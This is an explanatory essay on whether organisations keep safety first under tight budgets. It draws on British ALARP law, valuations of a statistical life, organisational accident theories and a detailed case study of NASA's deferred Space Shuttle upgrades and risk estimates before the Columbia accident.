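# Whether safety still comes first when budgets are tight: cases from spaceflight, rail, nuclear power, oil refining, submarines and AI

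## What it means for safety to come first when money is short

Organisations that run dangerous technology, such as railways, refineries, nuclear power stations and space agencies, usually have a stated safety priority, meaning they declare that safety comes before cost, schedule and output. But safety takes money, engineers' time, weeks in a schedule and, at companies that build artificial intelligence, computing power, all of which can run short. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations can still put safety first when that happens, while regulators have had to work out rules for how much safety is enough.

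The declaration that safety comes first cannot be literally true of any organisation that is still operating. If safety ranked strictly above cost, no saving could justify even the smallest added risk. Any measure that reduced risk would have to be funded before wages or fuel, and there is nearly always another such measure, such as a second inspector, a third backup pump or a lower speed limit. Spending would stop only when the risk reached zero. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, tells its own staff in *ALARP "at a glance"* that nobody can remove the risk of an activity entirely without stopping the activity. An organisation that applied the ranking literally would therefore spend all its money and close.

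An organisation that stays open has set a limit on what it will spend on safety, and an outsider can work out roughly what that limit is. A railway that turns down a £10 million scheme expected to prevent one death has shown that it will not pay £10 million to prevent a death, even if it claims in its annual report that safety comes first. Ranking safety first also doesn't help managers choose between one safety measure and another, which they have to do all the time.

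None of this makes the slogan dishonest. For a crane driver, "safety first" is a sensible instruction to stop when in doubt, with the assurance that nobody will blame them for the lost hour. The same words become a problem when they describe how a board divides a budget. There, the organisation needs an operative commitment, meaning one that changes what it funds, builds or stops when resources run short.

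### Five forms of commitment

Commitments to safety take five main forms, and they bind to very different degrees.

1. A ranking in words. An oil company's policy states that safety is its first value.
2. A safety floor, meaning a minimum level that must hold whatever it costs. Commercial aviation has a design target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, takes from US aviation guidance.
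3. A price per fatality prevented. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.
4. A reserved share of resources. A chemical company sets aside a tenth of its maintenance budget for safety work, and no plant manager may spend it on anything else.
5. A stop rule, a condition fixed in advance under which work must halt. A reactor's licence requires a shutdown once leakage from the cooling system passes a set rate.

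A ranking in words is easy to make, and people can make almost any cut while sincerely believing that safety still came first. Floors and stop rules constrain decisions most in a lean year because neither refers to money. For that reason, people also tend to reinterpret them, by recalculating the risk until it clears the floor or deciding that the condition for stopping has not quite been met. A price leads to the same decision in rich years and poor ones, provided that somebody applies it. A reserved share guarantees effort but not results, since the share may be too small or may go to badly chosen work. Real commitments often mix these forms. For instance, AI developers' safety frameworks, which link what a model can do to the safeguards the developer promises, contain both conditions for stopping and looser declarations of intent.

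### Risk as a number, and its price

Setting a floor or a price requires an estimate of risk. Probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) produces one by breaking an accident into chains of events and giving each event a probability. In an invented plant, a gas pipe leaks once in ten years on average, the detector misses one leak in a hundred, and one missed leak in ten meets a spark. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 gives one explosion in 10,000 years by this route. The analyst does the same for every other route anyone can think of, weights each by the harm it would do, and adds them up. The breakdown is often more useful than the total, because it shows which link contributes most to the risk and therefore where the next pound would do the most good.

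The analyst may have missed a chain, and simple multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A company that skimps on maintaining its pipes may well skimp on testing its detectors too. Pipe and detector then tend to fail together, and the true risk is higher than one in 10,000 years.

Turning a risk into a spending limit requires an exchange rate between deaths and money. This is called the value of preventing a fatality in Britain and the value of a statistical life in America. Both names are misleading. Little and MacLennan (2026) explain in *Health and Wellbeing Approaches* that the figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk across a population, not the worth of an identified person's life. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes how to calculate it by taking the average sum people would pay for a small cut in their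 own risk and adding up these payments until the combined cuts amount to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay £16 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.6 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

That is the British government's figure, in 2010 prices. The evidence for it is weak. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, traced it to a very small survey from the 1990s and recommended new research. The American figure rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. The price years and currencies differ, but no reasonable conversion makes the two figures equal, so the same calculation could justify a crash barrier in the United States but not in Britain.

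A similar gap exists within the British state. Little and MacLennan report that Treasury guidance values a year of healthy life at £70,000, based on what people are willing to pay, while the body that assesses treatments for the health service typically uses a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000. The lower figure has to fit within a health budget. An organisation that quotes a value for safety may mean either what people would pay for it or what a fixed budget can buy.

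### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law favours safety when weighing it against cost. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard usually defined by a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer may decline a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not.

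Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a measure if its benefits exceed its costs, whereas under ALARP the measure goes ahead unless someone shows that the costs exceed the benefits by a wide margin. That margin widens with the danger, because case law that HSE quotes elsewhere gives cost less weight as the risk grows. Most decisions involve no calculation, because inspectors compare what they find with recognised good practice. The exceptions are complex plants and new technology, where there may be no good practice to use for comparison.

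HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example of how to calculate what a company might have to spend to eliminate a risk. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Its estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant has 25 years to run. The expected number of deaths over that time is 20 × 0.00001 × 25, or 0.005. At £1,336,800 per death, the 2003 value, this comes to £6,684, and the injuries bring the total to £9,283. HSE then multiplies the total by a "disproportion factor", which it thinks unlikely to exceed ten for such a plant. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000.

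That looks like very little for twenty lives, but it is low because the explosion is estimated to be so unlikely. If the explosion were ten times more likely, the limit would be about £930,000, so whoever estimates the frequency in effect sets the budget. HSE warns that some inputs to these analyses have ranges of a factor of three or more. It does not accept the calculation as justification for an intolerable risk, or for departing from good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective.

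*Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), written for Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), describes a 2026 decision in which Network Rail, which runs the track, applied the test to three recommendations from accident investigators. Network Rail rejected changes to existing train protection equipment, prompted by a collision near Salisbury, as not reasonably practicable. It accepted two sets of improvements to the management of trackside vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost.

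The 1949 definition does not refer to what the owner can afford. ORR adds that duty-holders should judge whether a precaution's cost is disproportionate for each activity separately, not by the total cost of fitting it to every similar piece of equipment. A railway with a thousand identical hazards may therefore be obliged to make a thousand repairs, each proportionate on its own, in a year when it has the money for two hundred. The remaining repairs are usually postponed.

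### Deferral

Deferral means postponing a known safety improvement while the system keeps running. NASA deferred upgrades to the Space Shuttle before it lost *Columbia* in 2003. The letter by Godfrey and Hines describes a smaller case. Network Rail had built up a backlog of structural assessments, and ORR gave it until 28 February 2026 to assess every structure that had no recorded capacity. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, 27 sites (3% of the total) were still outstanding.

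Comparing costs and benefits tends to favour delaying a safety measure. HSE does not make this comparison for delay, but the figures in its chemical plant example allow it. Delaying the measure by a year adds about £371 of expected harm. Keeping the £93,000 for that year saves about £3,250, at the 3.5% that HSE gives as the minimum discount rate for costs. The saving is almost nine times the harm, so applying the disproportion factor of ten to the harm only just reverses the result. A company that ignores the factor will have the same reason to delay again when the year is up. To refuse the measure outright, the company must find that the cost is grossly disproportionate, and a regulator can challenge that finding. To postpone it, the company may only need to change the planned date.

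### Whether leaders can keep safety first

Scholars disagree about how far good leadership can resist this. The optimists' position, high-reliability theory, grew out of research that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts names Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and herself as the founders, with Karl Weick joining soon afterwards. They looked for organisations that did better than existing theory predicted. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in US air traffic control, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric's electricity grid, including the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the findings to five principles: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity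 to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise.

The strongest evidence for the theory is that these organisations ran hazardous operations at high tempo for years and rarely had serious failures. The theory assumes that organisations "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties", as the political scientist Scott Sagan puts it in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), so it doesn't require unusually wise or selfless people. Self-interest can also help. Roberts remarked in an interview with Vanderbilt University that nobody could sell airline tickets if planes kept falling out of the sky. Where customers would react that severely to accidents, executives who protect the safety budget also protect the company.

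The evidence on tight budgets is limited, though. The Berkeley group chose its cases for their good records, so the cases show that high reliability is possible but reveal little about how often leaders who aim for it succeed. ECRI's *High Reliability Organizations (HROs)* describes leaders who write safety into strategic plans "with generous budgets", but generous budgets can't be assumed when money is short. Hospitals have tried hard to copy the model, but Rangaraj Ramanujam, who studies medical errors, said in the same Vanderbilt interview that he saw success in only a few areas, including anaesthesiology. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

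In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow focused on the technology rather than its managers. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a small fault quickly became a crisis, partly because operators misunderstood the state of the reactor. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have such an accident, however much its leaders care about safety. His argument is strongest on remedies. Each added safety device is another part that can fail or give misleading information. Tightly coupled systems need central control and strict drill, but complex ones need people on the spot who are free to improvise, and an organisation cannot fully have both. If he is right, money can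 make such accidents rarer but cannot rule them out, and for some technologies the main decision is whether to run them at all.

Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested both theories on the command of US nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents, even though the enormous stakes, ample funds and military discipline should have favoured the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, which was apparently a bear, and a wrongly wired alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent the pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors to their aircraft. Sagan also added politics to Perrow's account. Leaders may sincerely put safety first, but the units below them care about output, careers and blame, so they hold back reports that would have helped the leaders learn. An optimist can answer that no warhead has ever detonated by accident,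 and near-accidents do fit either theory to some extent. Sagan's point about hidden reports still holds, because it also applies to organisations with good records.

Neither side says much about cost. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen puts it at the centre. He pictured daily work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure, and employees looking for less effort push it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures drive it towards the limit of safe performance. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and the ones that save money or effort persist.

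Backup defences make the drift hard to see. If a plant has several layers of protection, losing one has no visible effect, so the people who let it lapse get no warning. How close one department is to an accident then depends on which defences other departments have let lapse. Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Passenger managers, lorry companies, port designers and schedulers had each been adapting to local pressures, and none of them could see the whole system. He draws the same lesson from Bhopal and Chernobyl, which in his view were not coincidences of independent failures. His view conflicts with any risk analysis that multiplies probabilities as if the layers failed separately.

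This is probably the best account of how an organisation can have an accident without anyone deciding against safety. It is also hard to refute, because almost any history can be told as drift after an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the pattern, which shows that the idea is coherent but not how common the pattern is. Rasmussen did not think the drift was irresistible. He wrote that safety campaigns can counter it, but only for as long as someone sustains them, and that wider margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them. He put more hope in making the boundary visible to those who work near it.

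### Four questions for any case

When a budget shrinks, the high-reliability school predicts that determined leaders will keep safety work funded and cut something else, while Rasmussen predicts that safety work will slip in small steps, each of them defensible. Perrow's theory is harder to test this way because it allows for an accident under either pattern. The answers to four questions show which pattern a case fits.

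1. Did the safety work have money and a date? A project with neither is a statement of intent, and nobody can say that it is late.
2. What gave way when resources ran short? If the schedule or the output gave way, the commitment was operative, at least on that occasion. If inspections, spare parts or research staff went first, the real order of priorities was different from the stated one.
3. Who could refuse to proceed? A stop rule depends on a person with the authority to apply it, and that person's budget and career may be in the hands of the manager who wants to carry on.
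4. Did anyone calculate the risk of waiting, and write it down? A delay with an estimate attached is a decision that others can check, and its author has to defend it again if the estimate changes. Without one, the organisation is running a risk of unknown size, and the saving is the only figure in the accounts.

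## Space Shuttle safety upgrades before the Columbia accident

NASA began flying its Space Shuttles in 1981. Each Shuttle had a winged orbiter that took off attached to a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters, then glided back to a runway. NASA lost *Challenger* and its crew of seven in January 1986, and *Columbia* and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. Between the two accidents, NASA's leaders regularly said that safety came first. In September 2001, William Readdy, a senior spaceflight official, told a Senate subcommittee that NASA had "no higher priority" than flying its Shuttles and crews safely (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Shuttle Safety*, 2004). By then NASA had cut the Shuttle's budget for most of a decade, and it was cancelling or reconsidering upgrades it had ranked as the most important for safety.

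### The budget

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the fullest account of Shuttle funding. For fiscal year 1993 the White House asked Congress for $4.13 billion for the Shuttle. For 1998 it asked for $2.98 billion, or 27% less. The request for 2003 was $3.21 billion, and the Board estimated that, after inflation, the program had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade. NASA's auditors described the cut as "about a third". The Shuttle bore far more than its share, since NASA as a whole lost 13% of its purchasing power.

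Some of the reduction was harmless. Most of a $417 million cut in 1994 came from Congress cancelling a new booster motor, and an analysis from that year called the early savings a "healthy tightening up". Later savings were harder to find. NASA had no prospect of a bigger budget after the Cold War, but it kept all its main programmes, including the International Space Station. In 1994 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which draws up the White House's budget, ruled that any overspending on the Station must come out of the human spaceflight budget. The Shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the Station in 1997, and another $65 million in 1998.

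The figures below come from the Board's tables. The budget column gives what NASA actually allocated each year, and the workforce includes contractors.

| Fiscal year | Shuttle budget ($m) | Upgrades ($m) | Shuttle workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 3,772.3 | 454.5 | 27,538 |
| 1995 | 3,155.1 | 247.2 | 25,346 |
| 1996 | 3,143.8 | 224.5 | 23,625 |
| 1997 | 2,960.9 | 215.9 | 19,476 |
| 1998 | 2,912.8 | 206.7 | 18,654 |
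| 1999 | 2,998.3 | 175.2 | 18,068 |
| 2000 | 2,984.4 | 239.1 | 17,851 |
| 2001 | 3,118.8 | 289.3 | 18,012 |
| 2002 | 3,270.0 | 379.5 | 17,462 |

Between 1994 and 1999 the Shuttle budget fell by 21% and spending on upgrades by 61%. NASA could postpone upgrades and still launch, but it had to keep paying the people who prepared each Shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Office of Management and Budget and NASA headquarters held the total roughly level in the late 1990s by deferring both Shuttle upgrades and repairs to buildings.

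### The people who did the checking

Most of the Shuttle's operating cost was wages, so NASA saved money mainly by cutting staff. The Shuttle workforce fell by 42% between 1993 and 2002. The number of NASA employees in it, whose work included overseeing the contractors, fell by 55%, from 3,781 to 1,718, and the number at headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

According to the Board, NASA set itself a savings goal in 1991 partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the *Challenger* inquiry and added too many layers of safety inspection. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". The committee recommended handing operations to a single contractor, freezing the design, and shrinking the safety and quality organisation "without reducing safety". NASA's leaders accepted the advice.

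Others objected at once. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fatal Apollo fire in 1967, replied that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was dismantling a system in which government and contractor engineers checked each other's work. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, had already called claims that budget cuts would affect Shuttle safety "a bunch of crap".

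The cuts reached safety staff. Kennedy's director, Roy Bridges, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the reductions in his workforce, especially among people working on safety. After the accident, the Board described the safety organisation as chronically understaffed and found that the manager of the Shuttle programme had a safety staff of one. It also criticised NASA for making each programme buy its safety work from the agency's regional centres. Under this arrangement, a programme with less money got less checking, and safety staff depended for their jobs on the managers whose work they checked.

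In early 2000, NASA's leaders decided that the staff cuts had gone too far and started hiring. That March, an independent team led by Harry McDonald, the director of another NASA centre, reported that some important technical areas were "one-deep", meaning they had only one qualified person, and that the desire to save money was eroding risk management.

### A retirement date that kept moving

An upgrade costs about the same however long the Shuttle flies afterwards, but its benefit grows with each flight. For example, an improved cockpit might cost $500 million and enter service in 2007, with six flights a year. If the Shuttle retired in 2012, the cockpit would be used on 30 flights, at a cost of about $17 million per flight. Retirement in 2020 would raise that to 78 flights and lower the cost to about $6 million per flight. If the Shuttle retired in 2006, the cockpit would never be used,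 and the spending would bring no benefit.

The Board reports that between 1986 and 2002, NASA's expected date for replacing the Shuttle moved from 2002 to 2006, then to 2012, and finally to 2020 or later. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found that NASA had made no explicit assumption about how long the fleet would operate. The National Research Council's *Upgrading the Space Shuttle* (1999) reported that managers still did not know how long the Shuttle had to last, how often it would fly, or what it would do beyond supporting the Station.

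Meanwhile, NASA spent heavily on successors to the Shuttle. The government put $1.7 billion into the National Aerospace Plane before cancelling it in 1992. NASA abandoned two later projects, the X-33 and X-34, in 2001 after spending $1.3 billion. Neither vehicle flew.

Postponing upgrades would have been sensible if a replacement had been only a few years away. NASA's mistake was to keep relying on forecasts of an imminent replacement after several had failed. Upgrading a Shuttle that soon retired would only have wasted money, whereas flying one for another twenty years without the upgrade would put every crew at greater risk.

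### What NASA proposed, and what it dropped

NASA completed some important improvements in these years. Readdy listed a lighter external tank, modern cockpit displays and better main engines, and said the engine work had cut the risk of a failed launch by 80%. But after Kraft's report NASA halted some planned upgrades, and the National Research Council found that in 1996 the programme effectively stopped approving new changes. NASA soon reversed the freeze because it needed a robust Shuttle to assemble the Station. In 1997 it set up an office to rank upgrades, but spending on upgrades kept falling for two more years.

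In mid-1999 Goldin told the White House that the country faced a "Space Launch Crisis" and that the next year's upgrade budget was too small to improve safety significantly. Two close calls on a single flight that July added to the concern. Congress added $50 million for upgrades in 2000, half of it new money and half taken from Shuttle operations, and the president's budget for 2001 included a safety upgrades initiative.

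In September 2001, Readdy gave the senators a list of four high-priority safety upgrades. NASA believed that together they could halve the risk of losing a Shuttle. The cost of the electric power unit comes from a brief February 2001 news report in StrategyPage's *Space* (2001), and the other costs come from Readdy.

| Upgrade | Purpose | Total cost | Position in September 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
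| Electric auxiliary power unit | Remove toxic hydrazine fuel from the orbiter's hydraulic power supply | $224m | No longer an upgrade; research only |
| Cockpit avionics | Give the crew better information and less work | About $500m | First stage going ahead |
| Engine health monitoring | Cut the risk of catastrophic engine failure by up to 40% | $155m | First phase going ahead; second under review |
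| Booster steering | Replace hydrazine-powered turbines with helium | $207m | Under review |

Each orbiter had three auxiliary power units, which ran the hydraulics during ascent and re-entry. They burned hydrazine, which is poisonous and flammable. An upgrade project would have replaced them with battery-powered electric motors, removing that danger in flight and for ground crews. In June 2001 the Space Flight Advisory Committee, an internal NASA body, recommended treating the project as technology development, because the technology was immature, costs were rising and the schedule was slipping. NASA did so, and Congress cut $50 million from the 2002 Shuttle budget to reflect the cancellation. The recommendation looks like a technical judgement rather than an attempt to save money, because the same committee had said a few months earlier that Shuttle improvements needed about three times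 the money allotted to them.

The other projects ran into trouble because flying the Shuttle was becoming more expensive. In spring 2001 NASA found that its plans for 2002 would cost up to $218 million more than expected, partly because of contractors' pay, energy prices and extra work on the orbiters and engines. It eliminated the programme's financial reserves, delayed repairs to buildings and considered cancelling or postponing the second phase of engine monitoring, the booster steering and a change to the shape of the boosters' propellant. It tried to preserve six flights a year. In its next budget request NASA cut the five-year plan for upgrades from $1.836 billion to $1.220 billion. The Board says this was mainly because operating costs had risen while the total budget was fixed.

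NASA had less success getting money for ground facilities. It asked OMB for $600 million to repair them and got nothing, though Congress later provided $25 million for the building at Kennedy where workers assembled each Shuttle. NASA had hung nets there to catch concrete falling from the ceiling before it hit the spacecraft.

Readdy told the senators that NASA would start fitting the safety upgrades in 2007, two years later than the original goal, and that delay could expose crews to higher risk for longer than necessary. His figures allow a rough estimate of that risk. NASA then estimated that it would lose one Shuttle in every 483 flights. If the upgrades would have halved that risk, delaying them for two years, or 12 flights, added about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of another disaster. A White House committee had put the cost of recovering from *Challenger* at $12 billion, so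 the expected loss was about $150 million, without placing any value on the crew's lives. Postponing $1.1 billion of spending for two years saves about $70 million at a discount rate of 3.5%. On these estimates, the expected loss from the delay was about twice the savings. But NASA had to find the $218 million within a single year's budget, and no budget included the expected loss.

### Warnings and replies

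Senator Bill Nelson of Florida, a former astronaut, had asked for the September 2001 hearing. In his prepared text, *Remarks by Sen. Bill Nelson to the Senate Science, Technology and Space*, he argued that NASA was not putting "safety first" if it still based its budgets on a Shuttle replacement that was not coming. He accused "bean counters" at the White House of making engineering decisions and warned that underfunding the Shuttle greatly increased the chance of a catastrophic loss.

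Nelson overstated part of his case. He said that all but one of the pending safety upgrades faced cancellation or deferral, but NASA was going ahead with the first stages of two of the four main projects and with some smaller items. He also blamed the accountants for dropping the electric power unit, though NASA's own advisers had recommended dropping it. But he was right that NASA was cancelling or deferring upgrades so that flights could continue.

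Ron Wyden, who chaired the hearing, quoted Richard Blomberg, the head of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, as saying that nobody would intentionally cross the safety line, but that people could "get fairly close to the line without knowing it". This resembles Rasmussen's picture of organisations drifting towards a boundary they cannot see. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas, who had fought for money for Shuttle upgrades, objected to finding it at the Station's expense, because without a Station there would be no reason to fly the Shuttle. Twelve days later, five senators, including Nelson, wrote to a colleague on the appropriations committee that the Shuttle's budget was "dangerously inadequate".

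The NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *Space Shuttle Safety Upgrades* (IG-02-020) concluded that NASA had managed its approved upgrades properly, had chosen them using both numerical and qualitative criteria, and had funded them adequately for 2002. It also found that installing the upgrades did not disrupt the flight schedule. While the audit was under way, however, OMB published a rating of "ineffective" for the upgrades programme because of large cost overruns and long delays.

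Both assessments may be fair. The auditors' favourable findings covered only upgrades that NASA had approved for implementation, so they could not show whether it had approved enough. The auditors also noted that Congress and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel were worried about funding in later years. OMB also had grounds for complaint. In February 2001, StrategyPage priced the cockpit upgrade at $380 million and engine monitoring at $108 million. If those figures covered the same work as Readdy's, the cockpit estimate rose by about a third in seven months and the engine monitoring estimate by more than 40%. But OMB had also helped to hold the Shuttle's total budget flat, so higher costs in any part of the programme threatened the upgrades.

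### Would an upgrade have saved *Columbia*?

The physical cause of the accident had little to do with any of these projects. The Board found that 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and knocked a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When *Columbia* re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, superheated air entered the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside.

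An electric power unit, a better cockpit, engine monitoring and new booster steering would not have prevented the Columbia accident. The one change to the external tank on NASA's list was a new way of welding its metal, and nothing on the list would have kept the foam attached. The agency was also studying tougher heat-resistant tiles for the orbiter's underside, but the foam hit the wing's leading edge, which had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon instead of tiles.

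Two ideas from 1999 came closer to addressing the foam strike that destroyed Columbia. The National Academies' *Appendix C Shuttle Upgrades Presented to the Committee* lists a "carbon-carbon upgrade" among the proposals the National Research Council's committee considered. The council also urged NASA to seek more proposals for protecting the Shuttle from meteoroids and debris in orbit. A stronger leading edge might have survived the foam. But objects in orbit are usually tiny and extremely fast, and a panel that could resist them would not necessarily withstand a much larger, slower piece of foam. There is therefore no clear evidence that any particular deferred upgrade would have saved the crew, although the possibility cannot be entirely ruled out.

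Poor maintenance damaged the same panels in another way. Rain washed zinc from exposed primer on the launch pad onto the wings, where it caused pinholes in the carbon-carbon, but the Board attributed the fatal breach to the foam.

More money for upgrades would probably have gone to projects already on NASA's list, and managers had not recognised foam as a danger that belonged there. Foam had come off during a flight the previous autumn. Even after the strike on *Columbia*, managers told the Board that there had been "no safety-of-flight issue". NASA could postpone a new power unit because somebody had identified the hazard and designed a remedy, but it had not reached that stage with foam.

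### Money, schedule and the organisation

The Board nevertheless counted budgets among the causes of the accident. It argued that years of tight funding and schedule pressure had weakened the organisation that should have recognised the danger. Cuts had removed experienced people and duplicate checks. Safety staff depended on the Shuttle programme for funding and could not do their own detailed analysis, so they often had to approve the programme's conclusions or argue against people with better information.

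The schedule made dissent harder. By early 2001 the Station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House decided to put NASA on what the Board called probation. NASA had to complete a scaled-back Station on time and within budget, or lose the chance to build anything larger. The last American piece, Node 2, was due to fly by 19 February 2004, and managers dismissed suggestions that this date would be difficult to meet. NASA agreed to cut Shuttle flights from six a year to four, but the task force that proposed the cut wanted the savings to offset overspending on the Station. *Columbia*'s last mission did not go to the Station, but the orbiter was due to fly there that October, so a long delay to investigate foam would have threatened the timetable.

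The Board asked whether the budgets set by the White House and Congress had threatened safe operation, and found "no straightforward answer". NASA headquarters had considered the money sufficient until 1999. The Board found no evidence that merging many contracts under one company had by itself added technical risk, though it thought the change had made communication harder. Overall, it judged that the programme was "operating too close to too many margins".

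The *Challenger* accident is a problem for the argument. The inquiry into the accident had found a silent safety organisation, pressure to keep to the schedule and managers who had grown used to a known fault, all before the cuts of the 1990s. NASA's total budget was also smaller in 1985 than in 2002, at $11.6 billion against $14.9 billion, both in 2002 prices. Shrinking budgets therefore cannot have created these habits.

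The cuts may still explain why the habits returned. After *Challenger*, NASA added inspections and moved control of the Shuttle to headquarters, but it weakened both reforms in the 1990s. When Goldin decided in 1996 to return control to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, Bryan O'Connor, who ran the Shuttle programme, called it "a safety issue" and resigned. This version of the Board's argument is plausible, but nobody can test it the way they could test a claim about a power unit. A larger safety staff might have investigated the foam and grounded the fleet, or it might have accepted the same reassurances as everyone else.

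For that reason, the Board put more weight on authority than on staff numbers. Its chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", Graham Warwick reported in the aviation magazine *Flight International*. The Board recommended an independent engineering authority that could refuse exceptions to technical requirements. It cited the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a model and considered that programme relatively immune to budget pressure.

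### Upgrades after 2003

When *Columbia* was lost, NASA had just begun to plan for a Shuttle that would fly until 2020 or beyond. It requested $281.4 million for 2004 to start a programme to extend the fleet's life, which it formally established in March 2003. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2004), published on 15 January, still assumed that the country would need the Shuttle for another two decades. GAO said earlier upgrade efforts had failed because the Shuttle's expected life and mission had changed, which prevented NASA from drawing up a strategic investment plan. GAO also said NASA could not accurately estimate the cost of future upgrades until it decided how long the Shuttle would fly.

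The day before, President George W. Bush had announced that the Shuttle would finish building the Station and then retire in 2010. This removed the uncertainty, but also most of the case for long-term upgrades, since anything NASA fitted from 2007 would be used for only about three years. Warwick reported that NASA had to carry out the 15 most urgent of the accident board's 29 recommendations before the Shuttle could fly again. This requirement applied however few flights were left.

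## Probabilistic risk analysis of the Space Shuttle

To choose between a new power unit and better engine monitoring, NASA needed to know how likely each fault was to destroy a Shuttle and how much each upgrade would reduce that chance. In the Shuttle's early years, managers' and engineers' estimates of the overall danger differed by a factor of a thousand. After losing *Challenger* in 1986, NASA began to pay for probabilistic risk analyses (PRAs) of the Shuttle. Some led NASA to change how it looked after its Shuttles, but others had little effect.

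### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

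Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built them, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and their managers said 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' running time. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds, but only three of those failures came in the second half, because engineers had been fixing the faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more unexpected failure. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied one failure in 500 missions for each engine, not counting failures from faults that engineers knew about but had not fixed.

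The boosters could be judged on a longer record, that of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that these rockets were uncrewed, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

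Feynman also objected to NASA treating past success as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints on several flights before it burned through one on *Challenger*. Officials had noted that the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, and nobody knew why the damage varied from flight to flight.

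NASA similarly loosened its rules for the engines. It originally allowed a part to run for only half as long as two samples had lasted without failing. When inspectors found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that the limit. Officials defended the change by counting only broken blades, not cracked ones, as failures.

### Lists of critical items

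NASA's distrust of numerical risk analysis went back to the Apollo missions. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that to be cautious, early analysts used deliberately pessimistic failure rates for each part, which made success look very unlikely. A spacecraft with 100 vital parts, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, has a 95% chance of success. An analyst who assumes a 1 in 100 chance for each part gets 37%. When missions went well, NASA's managers lost faith in the method. A few years later, people at NASA were casually quoting failure rates of one in 100,000 or one in a million.

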